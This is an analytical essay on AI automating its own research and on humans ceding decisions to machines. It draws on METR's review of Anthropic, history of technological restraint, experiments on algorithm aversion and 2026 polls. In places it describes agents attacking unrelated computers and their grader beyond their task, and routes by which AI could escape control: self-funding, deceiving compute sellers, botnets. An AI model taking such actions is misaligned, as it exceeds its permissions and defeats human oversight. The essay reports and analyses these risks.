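Staff who used the strongest internal model told METR that they were around twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. If they were right, and overall progress only doubled, the formula implies that about 45 per cent of the process was still running at its old speed. If they were only four times as productive, the share would be about a third. These figures are rough, because the staff estimates came partly from informal polls and each further improvement may be harder to find than the last. But they suggest that in October 2026 labour still capped the speedup at well below tenfold.

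METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it isn't confident, and it changed its mind several times as more data arrived. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore can't check much of the assessment themselves.

Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that a company can meet this threshold when one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before, automated research is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it, and more acceleration is likely to follow. The doubling can be observed or expected, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expects from future models. Anthropic does not seem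 close to meeting the policy's other test, which is a model that could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost.

The announcement bears on permission as much as on labour, because people can only stop what they notice. In the late October filing, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later the company added that this had already occurred. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved lean towards thinking they had not.

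### What would end the need for permission

Reducing the need for human labour doesn't by itself give machines money, chips or legal rights. If Claude did all the research at Anthropic, the company would still have to pay for electricity, and its suppliers could still refuse to deliver. Automation might even make those suppliers more important, because once ideas and code cost almost nothing, progress depends mostly on how many experiments a company can run, which depends on chips.

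Replacing researchers with machines, however, removes people who could refuse to do the work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company decided not to renew the contract. If a laboratory needs only twenty researchers instead of two thousand, it has far fewer people to persuade, and the public loses nearly two thousand potential whistleblowers. The work then depends less on the consent of staff and more on that of the executives, investors and officials above them.

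The people who remain may also find that their authority is only formal. An executive who approves a training plan that machines wrote, based on tests that machines ran, is in much the same position as the loan officer with four hundred files a day. Anthropic warns in its filing that as Claude speeds up the company's work, the company may lose sight of some processes, which could become hard for any group of people to understand and control. It plans to record critical development work and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by humans or machines, but this would help only if people could judge the searches.

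To operate without any human permission, machines would need resources that nobody could take back. A machine that earns money for its owner isn't independent, since the owner can freeze the account. It would have to control its own income and find someone to sell it computing power. The seller might not know that the customer was a machine, and would then have given permission but hardly consented, like a director deceived by faked tests.

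A machine could also take what it needed without permission. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers at the company Hugging Face. Nobody had asked them to attack these targets, which had nothing to do with their task. They also tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The agents in the incident had permission to run, though not to do what they did, but a botnet would run without permission.

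A machine would still find it much easier to keep itself running than to build a better successor. A program that earned a million dollars a month could rent plenty of servers for copies of itself, but its yearly income would cover less than 0.02 per cent of Anthropic's computing bill next year. Hijacked computers scattered around the world would also be poorly suited to training, because the chips have to exchange data constantly over fast connections. Better methods could make training cheaper, so this barrier may not be permanent. While it lasts, machines could escape human control before they could improve themselves without human help.

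### Whether anyone could have chosen otherwise

People who can withhold permission might still never do so. Kaczynski thought that a complex society would carry its members along, an idea the political theorist Langdon Winner examined in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). Winner took seriously the feeling that technology runs by itself, but he attributed it to how people live with machines. He used the term "reverse adaptation" for the way people adjust their goals to fit the tools they have. Researchers might start by automating the work they already want to do, then come to choose projects because they can be automated. No one would have seized control from them, and they would sincerely say that they chose each project.

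If the constraint on human choice comes from economic and military competition, as Dafoe argued in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), then determinism is a matter of degree. A society has more freedom to choose if it has no dangerous rivals or can restrain them.

The historian Alex Roland objects to technological determinism even in war, where competition is fiercest. As Jedlička reports in *Why do we need social singularity?*, Roland compares technology to an open door that nobody is forced to walk through. People choose once when they invent something and again when they use it. These choices are further apart for a weapon than for self-improving AI. A government can develop a bomb and leave it in a bunker, but an AI company uses each model to build the next, so it has to pause deliberately if it wants time between inventing a model and using it.

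Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI meant to take over people's work, argues that humans have little choice about how technology develops. Its essay *The future of AI is already written* (2025) compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley rather than a captain steering a ship. As evidence, the company notes that inventors often make the same discovery independently, and that isolated civilisations developed many of the same things. In its view, machines that replace workers will be far more useful than tools that assist them, so somebody will build them, and people can only decide whether to hurry. The company profits if people believe this, but that doesn't make it false.

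Simultaneous invention is good evidence that one inventor's refusal changes little. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of a government ban on everyone, because most of the inventors in these examples faced no such ban. Technological development also follows the easiest path, which laws, taxes and insurance costs can change.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued the opposite in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She lists technologies that people have slowed or given up despite their value, including nuclear power, human cloning, geoengineering and much medical research. Some of this restraint did harm. American regulators prevented human trials of vaccines against strep A for about three decades, while the infection killed some half a million people a year. She argues that societies often hold back useful technology, even for poor reasons, so slowing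 a dangerous one is not a utopian goal.

She also doubts that AI is a race anyone should want to win. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state values winning at 10, losing to its rival at −10, and machines escaping control at −100, and that the chance of escape is p if anyone races. If its rival holds back, the state gets 0 by holding back too and 10 − 110p by racing, so racing is a mistake once p is above about 9 per cent. If the rival races, the state gets −10 − 90p by holding back. If it races too, with an even chance of winning, it gets −100p, which is better. Restraint can therefore last without penalties for racing if both states think the danger is real and each trusts the other to hold back. Grace and Mechanize disagree largely about whether those two conditions hold.

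### Technologies that people held back

In 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The researchers stopped, met the following February at Asilomar in California, and replaced the pause with safety rules, which governments relaxed as the experiments proved safe. The field was small and depended on public grants, and nobody lost much by waiting a few months. Human cloning has stayed off limits for much longer. Scientists announced the first cloned sheep in 1997, but no one has yet publicly presented a cloned person, and few people badly want one. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke a similar norm in 2018 by editing the genes of human embryos that became babies, a court sent him to prison, and no rush of imitators followed.

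These cases tell us little about a technology that promises wealth and military power. Nuclear power is a better test of whether a country would give up a source of wealth. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, although they could have produced electricity for years. But it could turn to coal, gas or wind instead, whereas a country that gave up automated research might find no substitute.

Efforts to restrain military power have had both a failure and a partial success with nuclear weapons. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep their results on nuclear fission secret, for fear that Germany would use them. The plan failed because one team, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris, published anyway. Later efforts to limit the spread of the bomb did better. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have it in the 1970s, but only nine have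 it today, and South Africa dismantled the bombs it had built. Inspectors helped to limit the spread because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large plants to produce, but they did not persuade the strongest states to disarm.

Restraint failed badly where no one could check compliance. The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons in 1969, and a treaty banning such weapons opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspectors, and a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons.

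Self-improving AI shares features with both. Like uranium, advanced chips come from few factories, and the largest data centres are hard to hide. But an inspector who finds a data centre can't tell from outside whether its computers are answering customers' questions or designing the next model. AI companies have also failed once to restrain themselves. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and no leading company paused. Amodei now says a pause would have made little sense then, because people could not have learned much about the risks from such weak models.

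Precedent therefore supports the view that people seldom hold back a technology that gives a large advantage to whoever cheats, unless they can detect cheating. It doesn't support Mechanize's broader view that people can't hold technology back. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has called for a way to verify a global pause, to be ready before AI can build its own successors.

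### Whose choice it is

A small number of organisations, rather than humanity as a whole, decide on training runs. Jedlička describes a few American corporations that control leading AI research with support from banks, investors and the military, and a parallel effort by the Chinese state. At Anthropic, the seven founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, while a trust elects most of the board. Citizens can influence such companies through governments, and local voters have begun to refuse data centres, but nobody has consulted most of the people a handover would affect.

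Restraint is easier to arrange with so few decision-makers, since a dozen organisations can bargain more readily than eight billion people, but a few opponents can also block it. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express. Donald Trump, who leads the government that could make a slowdown binding, did not. Neither did Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, which was among the business partners due to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares. Permission from people who profit by giving it is still human permission, but it is little evidence of what everyone else would allow.

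Amodei has gone further than most executives in naming a limit. He wrote in November that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but he did not say how much autonomy would be too much. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws that would set speed limits to prevent full self-improvement and require audits and outside evaluators inside each company. The evaluators matter because they could see what a new model is being used for. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes the idea but finds that the companies, because they also have trade secrets to protect, have not given evaluators the full access they promised.

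Anthropic has adopted a small limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer hopelessly inadequate and compares it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. He supposes that six more generations might separate the start of full self-improvement from dangerous capability, in which case the rule would add 84 days. Still, the rule creates a gap between making a model and using it to make the next one, and a company could choose to lengthen that gap.

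Competition makes a company less willing to slow down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the share filing as showing that Anthropic's business plan depends on self-improvement, that the company expects to lose to rivals without it, and that, apart from admitting evaluators, it won't act alone to slow down. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and companies can build it safely. Only the first reason is about rivals, so Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound everyone, including China. His answer would show whether Anthropic is continuing because of pressure from rivals or because its leaders want to.

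## Why people hold on to decisions, and when they let go

Executives can decide whether to build a more capable model, but most of the decisions it might take over belong to other people, who may not want to give them up. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people will do so by having them choose between deciding for themselves and leaving the decision to a program, often with money at stake. The results seem to conflict, partly because some experiments measure how much people like to decide and others measure how much they distrust machines.

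### Paying to choose

*The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) measured the control premium, the money people give up to decide for themselves. It analysed the choices of 50 people who picked one of two coloured shapes on a screen. In some rounds the right shape won £10, and in others the wrong shape lost £10. Participants first played 120 rounds alone, looking for a rule that made some shapes better than others. There was no rule, and everyone was right half the time.

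Participants then played another 120 rounds in which they could leave the choice to an adviser, which they knew was a computer algorithm. Each round had a different adviser, and participants saw its success rate and fee before deciding. If an adviser is free and right 80 per cent of the time, delegating is worth 0.8 × £10 = £8 on average and choosing for oneself is worth 0.5 × £10 = £5, so a participant who keeps the choice gives up an average of £3.

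Delegating paid in half of the rounds, but participants did it in only about 29 per cent. They refused in about 47 per cent of the rounds where it would have paid, and delegated in about 5 per cent of those where it didn't. On average, they were equally likely to delegate or refuse when the adviser was worth £8.15, so they would have been almost equally split on the free adviser in the example. That puts the control premium at £3.15 a round. Overconfidence explains part of the premium, since participants thought they picked the right shape 57 per cent of the time, but allowing for this only lowers it to £2.50. Participants were just as reluctant to delegate when they stood to lose money, although they could have blamed the adviser for a loss.

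Participants also estimated quite accurately how often they had been right to delegate or refuse. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues infer from this that they knew they were paying for control. But a participant could know that she was wrong in about a quarter of the rounds without knowing which ones. The sums were also small. The researchers drew ten rounds at random and paid the average result, so refusing the free adviser once reduced a participant's expected pay by £3 ÷ 120, or 2.5 pence. Refusals and other mistakes cost each person about 70 pence over the whole experiment. People might be less willing to give up a third of their salary to keep control.

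The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it shows that people like control, not that they dislike machines. People also give up money to keep decisions from other people. In an earlier experiment that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe, participants could bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. Given what they believed about their chances, they should have bet on themselves 56 per cent of the time. They did so 65 per cent of the time, giving up between 8 and 15 per cent of their expected earnings. A minister who won't let a program decide may be just as unwilling to let her deputy decide.

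Oddly, people care about choosing for themselves even between two meaningless shapes. The researchers suggest that making one's own choices is usually beneficial, because people know what they like and learn from the results, so they come to enjoy choosing even where it doesn't help. The researchers expect people to value choosing less when a choice is unpleasant or when they don't want to be responsible for it.

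### Mistakes that people hold against machines

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined that term for preferring a human decision-maker to a machine that performs as well or better. Participants played a business-school admissions officer and predicted from application files how well real students had done. They could stake a bonus on their own predictions or on those of a statistical model. Before choosing, some watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the true results, some made 15 predictions themselves, some did both, and some did neither. Participants' errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's. In another task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers, human errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

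In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to bet on it. Most people who saw both the model's predictions and their own saw the model do better. Even those who did chose it less often than people who had not seen its predictions, though in one study this difference could have been chance. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no predictions and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. People's confidence in their own predictions differed less, even though their mistakes were larger than the model's. It was 2.70 among those who had seen no predictions and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own, a difference that could have been chance.

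Algorithm aversion is narrower than its name suggests, because most participants who knew nothing about the model's record chose to use it. Participants were also more willing to bet on the model over another person than over themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger in people whom the algorithm could replace, though they base this on a comparison between separate experiments.

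The same researchers then tested whether people would use a model more often if they could adjust its predictions. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict how school students had ranked in a mathematics test, and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, 32 per cent chose to use it, compared with 76 per cent when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

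A second experiment, with 816 people, tested how much control participants needed before they would use a model's predictions. Only 47 per cent used the model when they could not change its predictions. When they could adjust them, 71 per cent used it, whether the limit was 10 percentiles or 5, and 68 per cent used it when the limit was 2. Two percentiles is about a ninth of the model's average error, and participants with that limit moved the predictions by only 1.33 on average. People who could adjust the predictions were also more accurate than those who couldn't, because more of them relied on the model.

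In a third experiment, people who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process, more likely to think the model was better than they were, and more likely to use it again. In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them, so the wish to adjust isn't specific to machines.

### When people prefer the machine

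Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference and called it algorithm appreciation. They asked people to estimate things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice that supposedly came from either an algorithm or other people. Participants changed their estimates more when they thought the advice came from an algorithm. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement. Experts in national security also relied less on the algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts worse.

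These results are more compatible with algorithm aversion than the term "algorithm appreciation" suggests. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail and could take as much or as little of its advice as they liked, whereas the admissions officers had to rely entirely on the model or entirely on themselves for their predictions.

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) found more persistent resistance when the decisions were moral. Across nine studies, people objected to machines making such decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. They objected partly because they thought a machine can neither fully think nor feel. They found a machine more acceptable if it only gave advice, but their aversion was hard to remove.

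*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Xin Qin and colleagues, tries to reconcile such findings with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The researchers propose that people prefer AI to a human only when they think it is more capable at the task and that the decision doesn't have to take account of them as individuals.

They measure the preference as the gap between the average responses to AI and to humans, divided by the spread of individual responses. This gives 0.27 in favour of AI when both conditions hold and 0.50 in favour of humans otherwise. If responses follow a bell curve, a random response to AI would be more favourable than a random response to a human about 58 per cent of the time in the first case and about 36 per cent in the second. Both preferences are moderate, and many people lean the other way.

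The two conditions explain most of the earlier results. Guessing a stranger's weight needs no personal treatment, and people expect a computer to be good at it. People think a model is less capable after watching it make mistakes. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of skin cancer patients, who often prefer a doctor to a more accurate program because they feel that a medical decision requires someone to understand their circumstances.

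A supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* separates all four combinations, using the middle rating on each scale as the dividing line.

| | Little need for personal treatment | Strong need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI rated as more capable | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI rated as less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

People's view of what AI can do makes a large difference in the left-hand column but almost none in the right-hand column. If opinions follow AI's actual progress, people should become more willing to let machines forecast demand or plan routes, but not much more willing to let them treat patients or judge people's work.

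That inference comes from comparing different studies, not from following the same people over time. Results also varied widely within each combination. Even in the most favourable one, the researchers would expect a new study's result to fall anywhere from −0.26 to 0.66, so it could easily show aversion. The articles they pooled go no further than 2022, before most people had talked to a chatbot. A program that remembers everything its user has told it may seem more personal than a doctor who has ten minutes per patient, which would weaken the resistance in the right-hand column.

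### Giving up control for better results

Schaap and Bosse (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, asked people to choose between an algorithm and a human expert when they knew what each would deliver and how much say each would leave them. Each of the three experiments had about 210 participants. In the first, the algorithm or expert would invest part of the participant's income. It offered a return of either 3 or 21 per cent, and either acted alone or left the participant the final say. The returns accounted for 20 to 26 per cent of the variation in preferences, and the final say for 1 to 2 per cent. When participants had a real pound to invest, the final say made no detectable difference.

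Dating was different. The agent, either a human or an algorithm, picked a partner with 75 or 95 per cent accuracy, and having the final say mattered more to people than accuracy. They slightly preferred a human matchmaker when both agents left them the same amount of control, but when only the algorithm let them decide whether to accept the match, they clearly preferred it.

Schaap and Bosse conclude that the public will adopt such technology quite easily in many areas. The investment experiments only weakly support this, because few people would give up an extra 18 per cent a year to keep the right to approve each purchase, and an honest adviser could not promise that much. A gap of one or two percentage points would have been a harder test. Participants could also only approve or block investments that someone else had chosen. They may value that less than choosing for themselves, as participants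 could with the shapes in the control-premium experiment.

People can be less willing to use a better machine when more depends on the result. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023), 143 German students imagined running a business and chose between an algorithm with a 70 per cent chance of success and a human expert with a 60 per cent chance. They earned €4 if the service succeeded, so choosing the expert cost them 40 cents on average. Overall, 39 per cent chose the expert. The share was 29 per cent when the business arranged dates or provided recipes or weather forecasts, and 49 per cent when it drove passengers, read medical scans or assessed criminal cases.

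Filiz and colleagues call this the tragedy of algorithm aversion, because people reject the better decision-maker where mistakes do the most harm. But in the experiment, a draw from a pack of cards determined success, and nobody's scan or prison sentence depended on it. Some students may have been paying 40 cents to express a view about who should judge a criminal case, which Bigman and Gray's participants could do at no cost.

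### Whether reluctance is fading

*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 results from more than 119,000 people and found a small overall preference for humans, of −0.15 on the same kind of scale. Participants in more recent studies accepted AI more readily, by about 0.02 a year once the researchers had adjusted for other differences. At that rate the preference for humans would disappear in seven or eight years, but the estimate is so imprecise that it is compatible with anything from four years to sixty. Later studies also asked about better AI, so the trend could reflect a change in people, in machines, or in both.

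They also found that people were less willing to accept AI that carries out decisions than AI that only advises. The difference was about 0.34, enough to offset some seventeen years of growing acceptance. People were also less willing to accept AI in moral tasks and in those involving private information. As companies move from chatbots that answer questions to agents that act, they may meet more resistance, even from customers who already like the chatbots.

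Li and colleagues found no detectable effect from involving people in the AI's work. This may not contradict the finding that people accept a model once they can adjust it, because the measure of involvement includes supplying data and going back and forth with the system, which may give a person no say in the result. The difference between AI that advises and AI that acts suggests that people care more about making the final decision than about being involved.

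### Reactance

A driver who willingly follows a route-planning program may turn against it when her employer orders her to obey it. The psychologist Jack Brehm called this reactance in 1966. When someone threatens a freedom that people believe they have, they feel an urge to restore it, and the option they are losing becomes more attractive. In the early 1970s, the Miami area banned laundry detergents containing phosphates. Michael Mazis and colleagues found that shoppers there thought more highly of these detergents than shoppers in Tampa did, where they were still sold.

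Reactance arises when a person believes she had a freedom and notices a threat to it, whereas people paid the control premium when nobody was threatening to take their choice away. A government that replaced every judge with a program on the same day would meet both conditions for reactance, but a bank that changed the default setting in its lending software would probably meet neither. Reactance is therefore a much better defence against an imposed handover than against drift. It is also weaker in people who grow up after a change, since they have no memory of deciding for themselves.

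### Reasons to let go

People often delegate to avoid the effort of choosing. The shape experiment left this reason out, because choosing a shape takes almost no effort, whereas choosing a pension does. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan unless they declined. Participation was 86 per cent among these employees, compared with 49 per cent among those who had joined in the year before the change and had to sign up. Many of the new employees also kept the contribution rate and the fund that the company had picked, though they could have changed them with a little paperwork, at no charge. Some may have taken the company's choice as advice, and others may have put off thinking about it. Either way, people who would pay to choose between two shapes may still let an employer choose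 how they save for retirement.

Delegating can also shift blame. Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, review earlier experiments in which people got others to lie for them, or avoided blame for an unpopular decision by having someone else carry it out. They expected managers to use an algorithm in the same way, and asked 288 people in Germany to imagine rating employees for either promotion or dismissal. About 25 per cent of those handling dismissals let the algorithm do the rating, compared with 21 per cent of those handling promotions, but this difference could easily be chance. Letting people watch the algorithm practise cut its use from 30 to 15 per cent, although it was about as accurate as they were.

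The employees were imaginary, so nobody could be angry with the manager. In real life, leaders are more tempted to use a machine to avoid blame, but this works only as long as the public doesn't ask who chose the machine. In August 2020, after protests forced the British government to abandon exam grades that a statistical model had helped to set, Boris Johnson told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results. The excuse was not very successful, as the head of the exams regulator had already resigned.

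Habit can keep people delegating after their original reason has gone. In *The Pull of the Past* (2011), David Neal and colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of the stale as of the fresh, though they didn't like it. In a meeting room, where they had no such habit, they ate less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh. Eating popcorn is very different from delegating decisions, but someone who asks an assistant to draft her replies every morning could likewise keep doing so long after she has stopped checking whether the drafts are good.

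People who become attached to an AI companion have a further reason not to leave. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older model GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users wrote that they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. In a four-week experiment with 981 people, Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025) found that those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But participants decided how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

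A person can be fond of an AI companion without letting it choose her job. Attachment matters to a handover of control mainly because it makes taking control back feel like a loss. Users of GPT-4o showed something like reactance, but on the machine's behalf, because they felt the company was taking away a model that was theirs. A government that tried to return decisions to humans after years of reliance on machines might face the same anger.

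### From one decision to a whole society

Only 7 of the 287 results that Li and colleagues pooled came from real settings. In the rest, people responded to a scenario or a laboratory task, usually once, with little to lose. These experiments are good evidence about what makes people more or less willing to delegate, since the researchers could change one thing at a time. But they are poor evidence about how much people will eventually delegate, because someone who refuses an adviser in an hour-long experiment may give in after a year of tiring days at work.

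The control premium also protects fewer decisions than it seems to, because it applies only to choices that people would otherwise make themselves. A loan applicant never decided whether she would get the loan, so replacing the loan officer with a machine takes no decision away from her. She may dislike being judged by a machine, but that is algorithm aversion, which depends on whether she thinks the machine is capable and whether she wants personal treatment. The officer does lose a decision, but the officer's employer chooses whether to make the replacement.

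People seem readier to hand over decisions that affect someone else. Of the 24 German students asked to run a dating service for customers, 18 chose the algorithm. In the other dating experiment, people imagined looking for a partner themselves and leaned slightly towards a human. The samples are small and the two set-ups differed in other ways. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis with a similar result. People preferred human advice when they were deciding whether to follow it, but rated AI advice just as highly when they were only bystanders. The preference for humans was also weaker when a decision felt remote. Directors who automate lending, and voters who let a ministry automate permits, are mostly deciding about other people, so their attachment to control may do little to stop them.

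For choices that people do make themselves, the premium would slow delegation but might not prevent it, because people lose more by refusing machines as the machines improve. Some people might still never delegate. In the shape experiment, a free adviser that was always right would have been worth £10 a round. If individual thresholds followed a bell curve around the average of £8.15, about a quarter of the participants would still have preferred to choose for themselves. Such people could preserve human judgement in private life, where each person decides for herself, but they would have much less influence in a company, where one manager decides for everyone.

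None of these experiments asked people to hand over all their decisions at once, or told them how many decisions everyone else had already given up. A person who likes to choose her own shapes might well vote against a general handover, but she could still fail to notice a gradual one.

### How little control is enough

People accept a model they can barely adjust, so token control could win their consent to losing real control. Suppose a program gives each loan applicant a score from 0 to 100, the scores are evenly spread, and the bank lends to everyone above 50. An officer who may move any score by up to 2 points can change the result only for applicants between 48 and 52, about 4 per cent of them. The program settles the other 96 per cent of cases, even though she can alter every score. If she reacts as the participants in the third experiment did, she will be more satisfied with the arrangement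 than if she had no say, and more convinced that the program is better than she is.

That would not require deception. Participants knew exactly how little they could change, and most earned more by accepting the limit. An officer might reasonably accept the same terms if the program is good and she can still quit. But her satisfaction would look like evidence that people are still in charge, which is dangerous for a society. A manager who wanted to automate lending without a fight could offer the two points and later cite the officers' approval.

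But each participant in the experiment saw only one limit. Those with 2 percentiles of control had never had 10, so they had lost nothing. If a bank let an officer overrule any score, then cut her range to 10 points and later to 2, she might feel each cut as a threat to her freedom and resist it. Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people will accept very little control when the alternative is none, but they did not test whether people would accept losing it gradually.

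## Public opinion and organised opposition

A loan officer who resents losing her say can do little alone, but officers, borrowers and voters can together strike, vote or smash the machines. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences says that writers on gradual disempowerment neglect this. He thinks they describe only the feedback that speeds up a handover and omit the feedback that slows it, such as when officers who have lost their jobs organise against the next bank that hands lending decisions to machines.

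### How unease could become resistance

People's resistance to AI starts with what they believe it is doing, and they may be wrong. Jedlička uses the example of a bank run, in which depositors who wrongly think a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, if the public blames AI for lay-offs that bad management caused, its anger can still lead to a law against AI. People who are convinced that machines will take over may also do what is needed to prevent it, which would make their prediction wrong.

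To organise, people need money, a political opening and some agreement about who is to blame, as well as beliefs. Jedlička imagines that AI could divide a country into two blocs. The "AI loyalists" would include everyone whose living depends on the industry's growth, from its engineers to its suppliers, and they would have most of the money. The "anti-AI radicals" would be people who knew AI mainly as the reason they had lost a job or their independence. He notes that many of the workers under threat today are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the workers harmed by earlier machines.

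Jedlička also expects countries to differ. The European Union has strong employment protection and welfare states, so it may absorb job losses with less conflict. The Chinese Communist Party can restrict how firms use AI and what people say about it, while the United States has relied mostly on voluntary rules. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be global and uniform. But a country that resists is still exposed to competition from those that don't, so these differences may not last.

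The "singularity" usually means the point at which AI starts to improve explosively and transforms society. Jedlička's main proposal is that the social transformation may come before the technology. He calls this a **social singularity**, a break in society that people cause because they expect the technological one. Protests and delays count only if they are strong enough to redirect how AI is developed, used or governed. Such a break might prevent the technological singularity, or the technology might arrive anyway. Jedlička doesn't say how much redirection is enough, so two observers could disagree about whether the same events qualified.

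Kulveit and colleagues could accept most of this and still ask how much power the opponents would have left. Employers give in to strikers because they need them back at work. If machines do the work, a strike costs the employer little, so opponents would have the most power in the early years, when the harm is hard to see, and little once everyone could see it. Jedlička reads them as expecting security forces with AI to hold off any revolution. The social singularity is in effect his answer to this timing problem, since people who act on what they expect can resist before the harm occurs.

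Yet he admits that revolts can fail, and that failed revolts can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also grants that disempowerment might proceed quietly for a long time before any unrest, and that a sufficiently advanced AI might foresee or steer an uprising. If he is right, a smooth handover is less likely, but we still don't know who would win the fight.

### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

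Pollsters surveyed Americans in several national polls soon after the heads of leading AI companies had called for a slowdown. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports on the AP-NORC research centre's interviews with 2,140 adults. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers many of the same topics. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describes a poll of 2,545 adults for ABC, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos. The table gives shortened versions of the questions.

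| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | How fast is AI developing in the US? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| AP-NORC | How important is it for the government to keep AI under human control? | "Extremely" or "very" important: about 80% |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
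| Quinnipiac | What should American AI companies do? | Stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47% |
| Quinnipiac | Should AI developers have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows them down? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | Is AI good or bad for society? | Bad 57%, good 42% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | How high is the risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI? | High 62% |

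The last question is the closest to being about a handover, and majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans called the risk high. But it is about losing a skill, so it relates more to the fear of drift than to the fear of a machine government.

AP-NORC's respondents were selective about what they called important, even though it is easy to tell a pollster that human control matters. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that only about half gave the same weight to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. This is in tension with a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from mid-September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans in that survey think the country must develop AI faster than China does, and that very few want to stop AI development altogether. People can hold both views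 if they want AI to be slower and safer but still want their own country to have it first, though a politician who promised both would have trouble delivering them.

The share of people who want AI companies to stop depends on what stopping means. Three in ten respondents chose a halt when Quinnipiac described it as lasting until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, which is a much milder proposal than giving up AI.

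Some of this unease is about people misusing AI rather than machines taking control. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. Most Americans evidently share Wiener's fear more than Butler's. A law that kept AI from criminals and tyrants might satisfy many of them, even if machines kept taking over routine decisions.

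The executives' warnings also seem to have changed few minds. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had already put the share holding that view at 63 per cent in February, although Pew let people say they weren't sure and 16 per cent did. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Any social singularity under way in autumn 2026 had not yet produced a sudden change in opinion.

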